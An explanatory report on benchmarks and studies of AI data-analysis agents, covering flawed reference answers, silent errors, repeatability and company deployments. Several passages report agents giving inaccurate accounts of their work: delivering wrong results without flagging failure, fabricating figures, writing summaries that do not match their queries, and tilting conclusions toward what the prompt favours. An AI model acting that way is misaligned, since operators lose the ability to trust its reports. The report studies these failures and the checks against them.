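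Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 76.6%, and its full run cost $52, or about 26 cents a question. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 2 points lower at less than a quarter of the price. That gap is about four questions and could easily be chance. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 65.7% for $1, or about half a cent a question. It was 11 points behind Fable 5.1, which is 22 questions, and an operator would notice the difference.

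ClickHouse gains if companies put agents on their databases, but it doesn't sell the models that the test ranks. The reference answers are a bigger concern. The original questions came with no validated answers, so Brown had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solve every question independently. If at least two agreed, their result became the reference answer. If all three differed, Brown dropped the question. All three models agreed on only 51.7% of the answers. Brown acknowledges that two models can be wrong in the same way and that nobody knows how often this happened.

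Dropping the disputed questions also makes the test easier. They made up 39 of the 243 questions that the reconstructed warehouse could answer. If Fable 5.1 had failed all 39, its score would have been about 64%. That figure is pessimistic because some of those questions were probably unanswerable as worded, and Fable 5.1 might have got others right.

In Brown's breakdown of errors, a wrong plan was the most common fault for every model with many failures. But 28% of Fable 5.1's failures came from choosing the wrong data, such as the wrong field, more than double the share in Ma and colleagues' study. There are only 18 ClickHouse tables, but they average 48 columns each, so there are many fields to confuse.

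### Several databases and facts buried in text

Ma and colleagues used interviews with six companies that were building such agents to decide how to damage their benchmark's data. Those companies kept data in several databases, identified the same customer or product in different ways, and left important facts in free text. Some questions also needed specialist knowledge. In the benchmark, 73% of tasks require matching inconsistent identifiers, and 84% require extracting values from text.

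In March 2026, *What is the Data Agent Benchmark?*, the benchmark's website by EPIC Data Lab and Hasura PromptQL, described 54 questions on 12 datasets. The current version has 104 questions on 17 datasets. In Ma and colleagues' tests of this version, GPT-5.5 had the highest pass@1, at 57%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 48%. GPT-5.5 cost an average of 93 cents per attempt, compared with $1.36 for Sonnet 4.6.

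Scores from different versions aren't directly comparable, because they depend heavily on the choice of questions. In a side experiment on the 54 cheapest questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60%, 8 percentage points above its score on the full set. GPT-5.2 scored 29% on the same questions and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55%.

Even with five attempts, no agent solved more than 70% of the full set. As with the spreadsheet tasks, an agent that fails a question once tends to keep failing it. Results also varied widely between datasets. GPT-5.5 answered every question about stock indexes correctly on every attempt, while no agent solved any question about patents. The patent records give dates in prose, such as "dated 5th March 2019" or "March the 18th, 2019". The agents tried to extract them with regular expressions, which are fixed search patterns, but no pattern they wrote covered every form. On a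 cancer dataset, a pattern meant to find MALE also matched FEMALE, so the agent recorded the wrong sex.

Wrong answers come mainly from faulty implementation and bad plans, but the split between the two is uncertain. Ma and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the failures, and it attributed 57% to implementation and 31% to planning. When they repeated this with GPT-5.4, the figures were 44% and 42%. Husain adds that many agents settled on a plan early and kept following it when the data showed it was wrong.

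Extra information helped much less here than in the simulated companies. Ma and colleagues normally gave agents a description of each database and hints about how the data was damaged. Removing both lowered accuracy by only 2 to 5 points. Two of the three agents did slightly better without the hints, since a hint about one question could mislead them on another. Extra information probably helped more in the simulated companies because an agent can discover a mismatched identifier by looking at a few rows, but it can't learn from any number of rows that the music store leaves test accounts out of revenue. A company deciding what to write down for its agent should start with the rules that the agent can't find in the data.

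### Long sessions

In most benchmarks each question is separate, whereas an analyst may spend an afternoon on follow-ups. *LongDS-Bench* has 68 sessions adapted from public data-science notebooks, with 2,225 requests in total, or about 33 per session. In one session, the user ranks countries as markets for Netflix. In the 18th request, the user tries a different definition of a long film for that answer only. In the 24th, the user asks for a comparison between the current results and the scores from before a penalty was added.

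Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the five models tested, got 48% of requests right on average, compared with 44% for GPT-5.4 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by nearly 47 points between the first tenth of a session and the last. Much of this drop comes from mistakes that carry forward. If the agent filters out the wrong rows at the fifth request, it may handle the tenth correctly and still get a wrong number. The scores therefore overstate how often agents make new mistakes, but the user still receives the wrong numbers.

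Agents also checked less as a session went on, taking 4.3 fewer steps per request late in the session than early. Clearing the stored variables partway through slightly helped sessions that were already going badly but hurt those that were going well. Operators therefore have reason to verify early results before building on them, and to restate a metric's definition when returning to an earlier version of it.

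*AIDABench* (Yang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test that covers the files analysts hand over as well as the numbers. It gave 11 models 603 tasks, mostly involving spreadsheets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score in March 2026, with 59.4% on a single attempt. It scored 68.6% on questions but only 49.4% when it had to produce a correct spreadsheet.

The best published result on each benchmark, newest first, is:

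| Source | Tasks | Best score | Model | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 80 spreadsheet and document tasks | 62.5% (pass^5) | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 256 tasks on simulated companies | 88.8% | Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 |
| Brown | 201 questions from ClickHouse staff | 76.6% | Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 |
| Ma and colleagues | 104 questions across several databases | 57% | GPT-5.5 | 2026 |
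| *LongDS-Bench* | 2,225 requests in 68 sessions | 48% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 |
| Yang and colleagues | 603 tasks, including charts and files | 59.4% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | March 2026 |

The results in the lower half of the table come from older models, and current ones would probably do better. GPT-5.5, which leads on the Data Agent Benchmark, scored 12.5 points below GPT-6.2 Astra on the spreadsheet tasks.

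### Wrong reference answers

A benchmark measures accuracy reliably only if its reference answers are correct. The audit by Jin and Zhu found errors in two widely used sets of database questions, affecting 52.8% of BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of Spider 2.0-Snow.

Errors in the reference answers can make a score too low or too high. If 10 of 100 reference answers are wrong, an agent that gets everything right scores 90%, while one that makes the same 10 mistakes as the person who wrote the answers scores 100%.

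Zhang and colleagues found a case of the second kind. The task was to count the customers who held Bronze status in a coffee chain's loyalty program on August 21. On August 26, the simulated company reassigned its members and overwrote their old status in the main table. The first reference answer, 880, came from a count of that table. The correct number, established from the log of past operations, was 826, which an agent could have found in a separate history table. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 880 in all 12 runs, so the uncorrected benchmark would have marked it right every time.

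The query is sensible, but the table has changed since the date in question, as with the deleted customers in the earlier retention example. Two models that both counted the main table would agree on 880, and ClickHouse's method would make 880 the reference answer. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence on any question where the obvious approach is wrong.

### Ambiguous questions and strict formats

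Benchmark designers work hard to remove ambiguity, because a question with two defensible answers is impossible to grade. When reviewers of the Data Agent Benchmark disagreed about an answer, the cause was nearly always unclear wording, and the team rewrote the question until the intended answer was clear. Zhang and colleagues found a tax question whose total changed by 24 to 35 cents depending on whether the agent rounded each sale or only the sum, so they specified when to round.

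This makes the tests fairer but also easier than the job. The operator who asks what share of January's users came back has not said whether background refreshes count or whether a month means 30 days. A benchmark score measures accuracy after someone has settled those definitions. The tests don't penalize an agent that never asks a clarifying question, but at work that agent would choose a definition itself.

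Strict formats have the opposite effect, since a correct calculation can be marked wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, models often computed the right numbers but returned names where the reference answer had ID numbers, or left out an extra column. Accepting such answers would raise Opus 5.5's best score from 88.8% to 94%. On three tasks that every model failed, 53 of the 54 failed attempts had the right numbers. Artificial Analysis also rejects correct values in the wrong form, but only if the question specified the form, such as two decimal places, which is reasonable to ask of an analyst.

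Brown's grader would have marked most correct answers wrong without a step that matches different names for the same column, such as `monthly_spend` and `total_dollar_usage`. Language-model judges also add some error. In a blind check for LongDS-Bench, people agreed with the automatic judge on 93% of verdicts, which is enough to distinguish a score of 48% from one of 32%, but not to be sure of a 2-point gap between models.

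### Saturation and memory

Old benchmarks become less useful as models improve. The best systems reach 91.2% on Spider, a set of database questions that has been public since 2018, but part of that score may come from memorization. Brown gave models the first 60% of a Spider question and asked them to complete it. The highest-scoring model reproduced the rest almost word for word, with a similarity of 0.89 out of 1. On ClickHouse's unpublished questions, the average similarity was 0.06.

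Newer benchmarks also become outdated. In June 2025, *DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of more than 450 tasks from a financial analytics platform. The benchmark's organizers have since stopped validating new results while they prepare a second version.

Artificial Analysis and ClickHouse keep their questions secret, which prevents models from memorizing them. But outsiders then cannot check the reference answers, and an outside audit found the errors in BIRD and Spider 2.0. Zhang and colleagues' simulator can avoid this trade-off because it can generate a new company and new questions within minutes or hours.

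### The software around the model

A benchmark score reflects both the model and the software that runs it, because the software controls what the model can open, how much of a result it sees and when it must stop. In the simulated companies, Gemma 4 scored 54.6% with search tools and 47.1% with raw files, although both gave it the same information. It failed to answer 8.3% of the time with raw files, against 1.2% with search tools. Opus 5.5 was almost equally accurate with both, but it used more than twice as many input tokens per correct answer with raw files.

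In the main test on the Data Agent Benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in their makers' own coding tools, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ran in a simpler loop that the researchers wrote. The ranking therefore compares three combinations of model and software, and Gemini might have done better in more polished software, though perhaps only modestly. On a sample of the LongDS-Bench sessions, OpenAI's coding agent Codex beat Gemini 3.1 Pro running in a simple loop by only 4 points, and the two systems differed in both model and software.

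A company's own agent is another such package, with its own documents and database connections. That alone can make the results companies report from daily use higher or lower than these scores.

### No human scores

None of these benchmarks has a published score for analysts who took the same test. Yang and colleagues report that experts need one to two hours per task even with AI tools, but that figure doesn't show how often the experts would be right on a first attempt. Reference answers can't be used as a measure of analysts' accuracy either, because the people who produce them have time for review and correction that a working analyst seldom has.

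The closest thing to a human error rate comes from Jin and Zhu's audit of BIRD and Spider 2.0, which found many faults in reference queries written by people. Those people were working with unfamiliar data and had no colleague to ask what a column meant, so analysts at their own company should do better, though nobody has measured by how much. Until someone gives analysts the same 80 spreadsheet tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 62.5% can be compared with the scores of other models but not with the accuracy of the person who would otherwise do the work.

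## Wrong answers that look right, and answers that change

A benchmark's grader can check answers against a reference, but an operator has to spot wrong answers without one. Crashes and empty tables are much easier to spot than silent errors, which are wrong results that look normal and come with no warning.

### How often wrong results look normal

Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, examined the failures of DS-STAR, a data agent that checks and revises its own plan as it works. The agent attempted 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks and scored zero on 580. In 405 of those 580 runs (70%), it delivered a normal-looking result and reported no failure. These silent errors occurred on about 38% of all tasks.

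Yan and colleagues assigned each silent error to one of five categories, all of which can occur in retention analysis:

| Category | What it could look like in a retention table |
|---|---|
| Wrong scope or selection | Test accounts count as customers |
| Wrong transformation | A join multiplies the rows |
| Wrong calculation | An average ignores the sizes of the cohorts |
| Wrong output | The table gives counts where the question asked for percentages |
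| Fabricated or unsupported data | An invented figure fills a month with no records |

One task was to show two top-five rankings side by side. The agent joined the two tables without specifying how their rows matched, so the software paired every row of one with every row of the other. The resulting table had 25 rows instead of five, but it was well formed, and nothing in the run signaled a problem. In another task, a join dropped an entire year because one of the two tables had no matching rows for it.

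### Checking a query before it runs

Yan and colleagues built RADAR, a system that checks an agent's operations against what it has already recorded about the data. A query goes through these steps:

1. The agent loads a table and inspects its columns. RADAR records the number of rows, the column names and the values found.
2. The agent proposes a query and names the tables it will use.
3. RADAR goes through its rules. It skips any rule that does not fit the query or that needs information it has not recorded.
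4. If a recorded fact contradicts the query, RADAR refuses to run it and returns the conflict, the evidence and a hint.
5. Otherwise the query runs, and RADAR records the result. If the result is empty, RADAR also returns details of the filters and join keys, and the agent decides whether an empty answer makes sense.

An agent might query for rows where the country is "United States" when the column contains only "USA" and "Canada". RADAR rejects the query if it has a complete list of the column's values. If it has only a preview of the table, it lets the query run, because "United States" might appear further down. In the ranking task, RADAR had recorded five rows in each table and found no condition for pairing them. It prompted the agent for one, and the agent then matched the entries by rank.

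RADAR made fewer silent errors than DS-STAR, but the improvement was uneven:

| Share of delivered results with a silent error | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Any category | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Wrong transformation | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | 15.6% |

A faulty transformation often leaves evidence in the data, such as 25 rows produced from two five-row tables, but a wrong selection usually doesn't. A query that counts all 1,000 of the invented company's January accounts is as consistent with the database as one that counts the 900 real customers. The first query is wrong because the operator wants to count customers, and RADAR leaves the interpretation of the question to the model. Some transformation errors would also go undetected. The rule that stopped the 25-row table would not stop the retention query with the missing DISTINCT, because that query specifies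 how to pair the rows.

The checks account for only part of the improvement, since RADAR also helps the agent find and read the right files. Across all 1,054 tasks, RADAR made 289 silent errors, compared with 377 when the checks were switched off and 409 when file exploration was switched off.

Both agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap model. RADAR cost $1.16 to run on all 104 tasks in KramaBench, a benchmark of scientific and legal data. A stronger model might make fewer silent errors with or without the checks, but Yan and colleagues did not publish an audit of one. When they ran KramaBench with GPT-5.6 Luna, RADAR's score rose only from 0.723 to 0.738. KramaBench is one of the few of these benchmarks with a score for human experts, who also fell well short of perfect at 0.768.

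### Explanations that do not match the query

Operators who cannot read SQL may rely on the agent's description of what it did. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, tested whether such descriptions match the queries. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a set of 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, one of the benchmarks that Jin and Zhu audited. In one version of the test, the model briefly summarized the operations it intended before writing the SQL. Of the 100 queries, 83 ran, but only 67 were consistent with both the summary and the final answer. In the other 16 cases, an operator could have read, for example, that the figure excluded trial accounts when the query had included them.

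The mismatch disappeared, at least by this measure, when the model filled in a structured form listing the tables, filters, join and formula before writing the query. All 82 queries that ran were consistent. A program can also compare a form with the SQL more easily than it can compare a paragraph.

Dutta and Moharir also looked for correct answers that came from faulty queries. A query that fails to exclude trial accounts gives the right total if no trial account spent anything that month, but it may give a wrong one the next month. Each version of the test produced between 20 and 24 correct answers, and the checker rejected the queries behind 11 to 13 of them. The true rate of lucky answers could be much lower, because the checker sometimes rejects a valid query that is written differently from the reference query. Errors in the benchmark add to the uncertainty.

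Longer reports also leave out some of the choices made in an analysis. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, compared code with written reports for 204 analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19 by human teams, all of the same soccer data. Using language models to extract the choices, they recovered about 64% of those in the AI's code from its reports, and 53% of those in the human teams' code from theirs. The choices that reports did mention matched the code 92% of the time for the AI and 85% for the humans. An analyst who needs to know how a figure was produced should therefore read the code, whether an AI or a person wrote it.

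### Permission to answer "cannot be determined"

Agents often get data through an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. If a request misspells a filter's name, some APIs ignore the filter and return a count of everything, with the usual success code. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested plausible mistakes on 15 public research APIs. Eleven gave a misleading result without an error message at least once, and one count was 691 times too large.

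Arithmetic can reveal an ignored filter without a reference answer. For any set of records and any condition,

count(condition true) + count(condition false) = count(all)

The retention example has 900 customers and 100 test accounts, 1,000 accounts in total. If the API ignores the filter, it returns 1,000 for both requests, and the counts add up to 2,000 instead of 1,000. The test takes two extra queries. It assumes that the condition is either true or false for every record, so empty cells can break it, just as empty payment codes disrupted the banking query in the simulated companies.

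Dip and colleagues then tested what agents do with the result of such a check. The agents had to count how many of 400 catalog records met two or three conditions, using an API with deliberate faults. The table shows how often they reported a wrong count:

| What happened after a suspect count | Seven open-weight models, average | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
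| Nothing | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| The agent received a warning | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| The agent received a warning and could answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| The software withheld the count | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

A warning alone made little difference to the open-weight models. In an earlier version of the experiment, agents still reported the suspect count in 64% of the runs with a warning, though their stated confidence fell. Adding permission not to answer cut the average error rate from 70.1% to 18.2%, but the rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 59%.

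Allowing a model to answer "cannot be determined" helps only when there is evidence of a fault. Without the check, a prompt that allowed this answer left 73.3% of answers wrong, almost the same as with no safeguard. A wrong count of 1,000 looks the same as a correct one, so nothing in particular would lead the model to decline. A company that adds this permission to its agent's instructions without adding any checks should expect little improvement.

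Letting models decline to answer can also reduce the number of correct answers. With a warning and permission to decline, the open-weight models gave the correct count in only 5.0% of the faulty runs, down from 16.4% with no safeguard. The GPT-5.6 models became less accurate even when the API worked properly, falling from 92.1% to 78.7%. When the software withheld suspect counts instead, their accuracy with a working API was 98.1%. But the software can withhold a wrong count only if its check detects the fault. On six types of fault that Dip and colleagues added later, withholding reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

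Sending every request twice did not help, and 74.4% of answers were still wrong. The API made the same mistake both times.

### The same request, run again

Repetition is more useful when the variation comes from the model. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, gave six models a task that a manager might give a junior analyst. Using data on 3,718 appointments to public bodies in the Canadian province of New Brunswick from 2013 to 2024, the models had to write code that identified reappointments, computed a reappointment rate for each organization and year, and estimated whether that rate varied with the number of appointments. Each model attempted the task ten times at every combination of two prompt styles and four temperature settings, for a total of 480 attempts. Temperature controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, and the lowest setting is zero.

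Results sometimes differed between repeats even at a temperature of zero. Finding reappointments resembles computing retention, because the code has to identify a person's first appearance and then any later ones. The scripts differed in how they sorted the records, how they handled missing organization names and which records they included. Where a model's reappointment rates differed from a human analyst's, they were almost always lower. In the last step, the estimated relationship varied in size and direction. Most runs matched the human analyst's finding that it was not statistically significant, but a few would have led to the opposite conclusion.

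Cui and Alexander do not treat the human result as the correct one, because their instructions left some choices open. Their study therefore shows that results vary, but not how much of the variation is error. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, wrote their code without seeing what it produced. Results might vary less or more with an agent that inspects its output.

A study with a known answer can isolate the errors. Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues (2026), in *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents*, simulated a supply chain in which some suppliers delivered poor batches of certain products. The data had no column for quality, so the agents had to trace the problem through later orders and sales and name the responsible pairs of supplier and product. The score was

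score = (faulty pairs the agent named) / (all pairs that were faulty, named or both)

If four pairs are faulty and an agent names three of them plus a harmless one, it scores 3/5, or 0.6. The study ran 15 combinations of model and reasoning effort on four versions of the task, five times each. The table shows some of the results. Relative spread is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, so a higher number means less consistent scores.

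| Model | Reasoning effort | Mean score | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Extra high | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.2 | Extra high | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | Low | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 0.34 | 0.72 |

Some models got perfect scores, so the task was solvable and the spread reflects mistakes. A less ambiguous prompt did not help. The average score across all models was 0.39 with that prompt and 0.41 with the short one. More reasoning effort made GPT-5.4 more accurate and more consistent, but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less accurate and less consistent. The study dates from May 2026, and newer models would probably do better. Five runs per version give only a rough estimate of spread.

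When a model is inconsistent, as GPT-5.4 is at low effort, an operator can easily test its answer by running it again. If the two lists of suppliers differ, at least one is wrong. An operator who runs it only once can't see the inconsistency, and may trust the agent too much if that run happens to be good.

### Many AI analysts, one dataset

Business questions often have several defensible answers, so two runs can differ without either being wrong. Researchers study this by giving the same data and hypothesis to many analysts who work separately. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) used four AI models as the analysts: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. Across 4,946 runs, the models tested three hypotheses, including whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players and whether AI assistance slows programmers down.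 The instructions specified which quantity to estimate but let the models choose the method.

An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read the full record of each run and rejected about a third. Some of the rejected runs contained invented results, estimated the wrong quantity or gave no measure of uncertainty. The 3,303 that passed still reached different conclusions. On the third hypothesis, about television news and political views, even the direction of the effect varied. The differences came from ordinary choices, such as which other factors to control for and whether to combine several election years. The line between mistakes and defensible choices depends on how that model judged each run.

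Instructions affected both the rate of mistakes and the conclusions. The auditor rejected 23% of runs with neutral instructions and 57% of runs whose prompt openly encouraged the model to look for a supportive result. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most partisan instructions than under the most skeptical, depending on the dataset. Just calling the hypothesis plausible had a modest effect. An operator who asks an agent to find evidence that a new feature improved retention therefore takes a bigger risk than one who mentions expecting an improvement.

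In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents independently estimate how six features of the market had changed per year. One hundred agents ran Sonnet 4.6 and 50 ran Opus 4.6. The data, about 7 billion rows, covered every trade and price quote from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index.

One of the six was trading volume. Agents that measured it in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, and agents that measured it in shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both are correct, because fewer shares changed hands over the decade but at higher prices. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the estimates, was 10.7 percentage points overall but no more than 0.25 points among agents that used the same unit. Nearly all of the disagreement therefore came from the choice of unit rather than from mistakes in the calculation.

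Differences were harder to explain for other questions. Estimates of the change in market efficiency had an interquartile range of 2.4 points, and no single choice explained more than 17% of the variation. When several runs give different results, comparing their definitions is a good first step, but it won't always explain the difference.

In Gao and Xiao's study, 42% of the AI agents changed a measure after written reviews by other agents, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same. After the agents then saw the five top-rated reports, 87% of those that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. For market efficiency, many adopted the measure in the top reports, which narrowed the spread, but Gao and Xiao attribute this to imitation. A company that wants to learn from several runs should keep them separate until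 each has produced an answer.

Using more than one model can also reveal choices that rerunning a single model would miss. All 50 Opus agents chose one type of efficiency measure, while 87% of the Sonnet agents chose another, so rerunning Opus alone would not have revealed the alternative. Gao and Xiao also ran 35 agents on OpenAI's Codex, and 34 of them measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. Two randomly chosen Claude agents would differ on whether to use shares about 48% of the time, compared with about 6% for two Codex agents. An operator could run Codex several times, find a fall in share volume each time, and not learn that dollar volume had risen.

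### Compared with human analysts

Human analysts disagree in the same way. In 2018, Silberzahn and colleagues gave the soccer data to 29 teams. Twenty found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players and nine did not. The estimated odds of a red card for those players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times the odds for others. Later, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

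Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, repeated the immigration study with 20 runs each of Claude Code, using Opus 4.7, and Codex, using GPT-5.5. They compared the results with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams. Most teams and runs produced many estimates, which fell into these groups:

| Analysts | Estimates | Significantly negative | No clear effect | Significantly positive |
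|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 human teams | 342 | 22.1% | 58.5% | 19.4% |
| 20 Codex runs | 359 | 23.4% | 60.8% | 15.8% |
| 20 Claude Code runs | 1,058 | 19.3% | 76.8% | 3.8% |

Codex's repeated answers varied about as much as the answers from different human teams, and Claude Code's varied less. An AI assistant that changes its answer is therefore not necessarily less reliable than an analyst. A company that assigns each question to one analyst never sees how much a second analyst's answer would differ.

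Less disagreement can also mean that the agents overlook reasonable methods. In the market study, all 150 Claude agents fitted a straight-line trend. In an earlier study of similar questions, 58% of the 164 human teams calculated relative changes instead. Gao and Xiao note that the wording of their instructions may have favored a trend.

An assistant's stated conclusion can be less stable than the numbers behind it. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs declaring support rose from 10% to 90%, but the estimates hardly changed. Operators who read only the summary would have thought the result had reversed.

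Most of this variation disappears once the method is fully specified. In a separate test, the same agents tried to reproduce 72 published figures from an earlier immigration paper. With the original code, both matched every figure exactly. With only a description of the methods, they matched about 1% or less exactly, although they usually got the direction and significance right. The paper left out four choices about preparing the data, including how to handle an income of 999,996, which was a code for "no answer". A company can avoid the same problem by saving the query that defines a metric along with the metric's description.

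### Which method catches which error

Automatic checks, repeated runs and human knowledge catch different errors:

| Error | Automatic check | Separate repeated runs | Someone who knows what the question meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rankings joined into 25 rows | Yes, from the row counts | Only if another run avoids it | Yes, if they look at the table |
| An API ignores a filter | Yes, if the parts must add up to the whole | No, because the fault repeats | Only if the total looks odd |
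| An agent misses some faulty suppliers | No | Often, because the lists differ | Rarely, without redoing the work |
| Volume in shares when the operator meant dollars | No | Only if the models choose differently | Yes |
| Test accounts counted as customers | Only if someone has written the rule down | Only if another run excludes them | Yes |

Repeating an analysis is least likely to expose an error when every run makes the same natural assumption, as with the count of Bronze customers. In the benchmarks, failures tended to concentrate in particular tasks.

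Automatic checks cost little and can run on every query, so it makes sense to use them first. Running the query again on another company's model can then reveal unstable results and some differences in how terms are defined. A person's time is best spent on questions neither method can settle, such as which records belong in the count and what the operator meant by "customer" or "active". In Yan and colleagues' audit, more than half of the silent errors that remained with RADAR involved scope or selection.

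## What companies report from daily use

Many silent errors concern what a question means, such as whether test accounts count as customers. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the two best-documented deployments, try to prevent these errors by writing rules that their internal agents can look up. Both companies sell the models they describe, so they gain if others copy their approach, but they also report experiments that failed.

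### Anthropic's three causes of error

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude handles 95% of the company's business analytics queries with about 95% accuracy. Claude never got more than 21% of Anthropic's test questions right without written guidance. With guidance, it consistently scored above 95% overall and often around 99% in some subject areas.

The data team attributes most wrong answers to three causes:

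| Cause | How it could affect a retention rate | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous terms | Several tables list "active" users, and the agent picks the wrong one | One approved table and definition for each concept |
| Stale definitions | The agent counts an event that engineers have since renamed | Changing the guidance whenever the data changes |
| Failed retrieval | A note says to exclude test accounts, but the agent never opens it | Short guides that direct the agent to the right file |

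Ambiguity is the most common problem, so Anthropic keeps a small set of approved tables and retires near-duplicates. Automated checks reject code that bypasses the approved tables, and teams that don't build on them have to explain why.

### Semantic layers

Anthropic's agent has to try the semantic layer first. A semantic layer is a maintained set of metric definitions that gives a term such as "active user" one fixed calculation. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) describes two forms. In one, the agent requests a metric by name, and software turns the request into SQL with the joins and exclusions already in place. In the other, the model reads the definitions in a document and then writes its own SQL, so it can still misapply them.

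Anthropic uses the first form, and the agent gets the same number the company's dashboards show. The agent may write its own SQL only if the layer doesn't cover the question. In the instructions, Anthropic rebuts common excuses for skipping the layer, including that a question involves cohorts, and warns that most wrong answers come from agents writing their own filter for a group of users when an approved one exists. In the earlier retention example, an approved "customers" filter would have given 40% instead of 46%.

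A shared definition makes answers consistent, but this helps only if the definition and the underlying data are correct. If the layer computed retention from the `accounts` table after the 150 deletions, every dashboard and agent would report 48%.

Anthropic tried having a model write the definitions from raw tables and old queries. These definitions looked plausible but contained the ambiguities the team wanted to remove. Test scores were also lower than with a smaller set written by people. Claude now drafts the documentation, but a person is responsible for each definition.

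Rumiantsau and Fokeev of Cube, which sells semantic layers, measured the effect of a definitions document by itself on 100 questions about a retail dataset. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had one attempt per question. They scored between 45.5% and 50.5% with only the table structure, and around 68% with a four-kilobyte document, about two pages long. Nearly a third of the answers were still wrong. Anthropic's much larger gain also reflects approved tables, detailed instructions and an agent that can check its results and try again.

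Rumiantsau and Fokeev also cite a test by dbt Labs, another seller of semantic layers. Failures were typically refusals when the semantic-layer software compiled the SQL, but wrong numbers presented confidently when the model wrote it. A refusal delays an operator but doesn't put a false figure in a report.

### Guidance files and retention curves

Anthropic calls its guidance files "skills", which are folders of text that the agent reads when it needs them. A short main file directs the agent to one of about 30 reference files, each covering one subject. These explain what a row in each table represents, what the table leaves out and which mistakes are common. The main file also defines recurring terms. For example, "last month" means the last complete calendar month, which avoids the unfinished periods that distort retention tables.

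*Self-service data analytics in Slack* (Peng and Zhao, August 2026) describes how Anthropic made the agent available in its workplace chat. Peng and Zhao had expected information about tables and metrics to be enough. The numbers were correct, but people also asked what was causing a dip or what a figure would be at the end of the month. The team therefore added files on how analysts work, including one on cohorts and retention. That file contains the standard cohort definitions, the template for the retention curve that leadership sees, and warnings about left-censoring and survivorship.

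Left-censoring occurs when some users joined before the records began. If a company's event log starts in January, a customer who joined three years earlier first appears in January and looks new. Such customers tend to stay, so they raise the January cohort's retention. Survivorship bias occurs when the data includes only the people who remain, as with the deleted customers. A warning can prompt the agent to look for these problems, but correcting them requires a record of when people joined.

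The Slack agent may not have access to the original sign-up log, because for privacy and quality reasons it can read only approved tables, not raw event logs. A person would therefore have to recount customers from that log to find the deleted ones.

### What failed and what cost extra

The accuracy of Anthropic's assistant on test questions fell from about 95% at launch to about 65% a month later, because the tables kept changing while the guidance stayed the same. The team then moved the guidance into the same code repository as the programs that build the tables. An automatic check now flags any change to a reporting table that doesn't also change the guidance, and about 90% of changes to the data models include an edit to the guidance. The Slack agent rereads the guidance files at the start of every conversation, since the tables can change several times a day.

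More documentation did not always help. At one point, three successive rounds of additions each lowered the scores.

Having another agent challenge each draft answer raised test accuracy by 6%, but used 32% more tokens and took 72% longer. If the final accuracy of 95% includes this review, errors fell from about 11 to five per 100 answers, which justifies the delay for a board report. Using a cheaper model as the reviewer lost most of the benefit and saved little time.

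Anthropic says it has no robust solution for silent errors. Each answer has a footer that gives its source, how recent the data is and who is responsible for it. A person must approve anything that goes to leadership, and a daily test compares the main metrics with an approved dashboard. That test can't catch a mistake in the answer to a question nobody has asked before. Peng and Zhao add that silent errors are harder to notice in Slack, because a user may receive a single number without the trend line that would make it look odd.

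### OpenAI's six layers of context

OpenAI has published more about how its agent finds information than about how often it is right. Xu and colleagues describe six sources, which they call layers of context:

1. Column names, links between tables, and past queries
2. Descriptions written by people who know the tables
3. Descriptions written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after it reads the code that builds each table
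4. Company documents and messages
5. Corrections saved from earlier conversations
6. Live queries to the data warehouse, for when the stored information is missing or out of date

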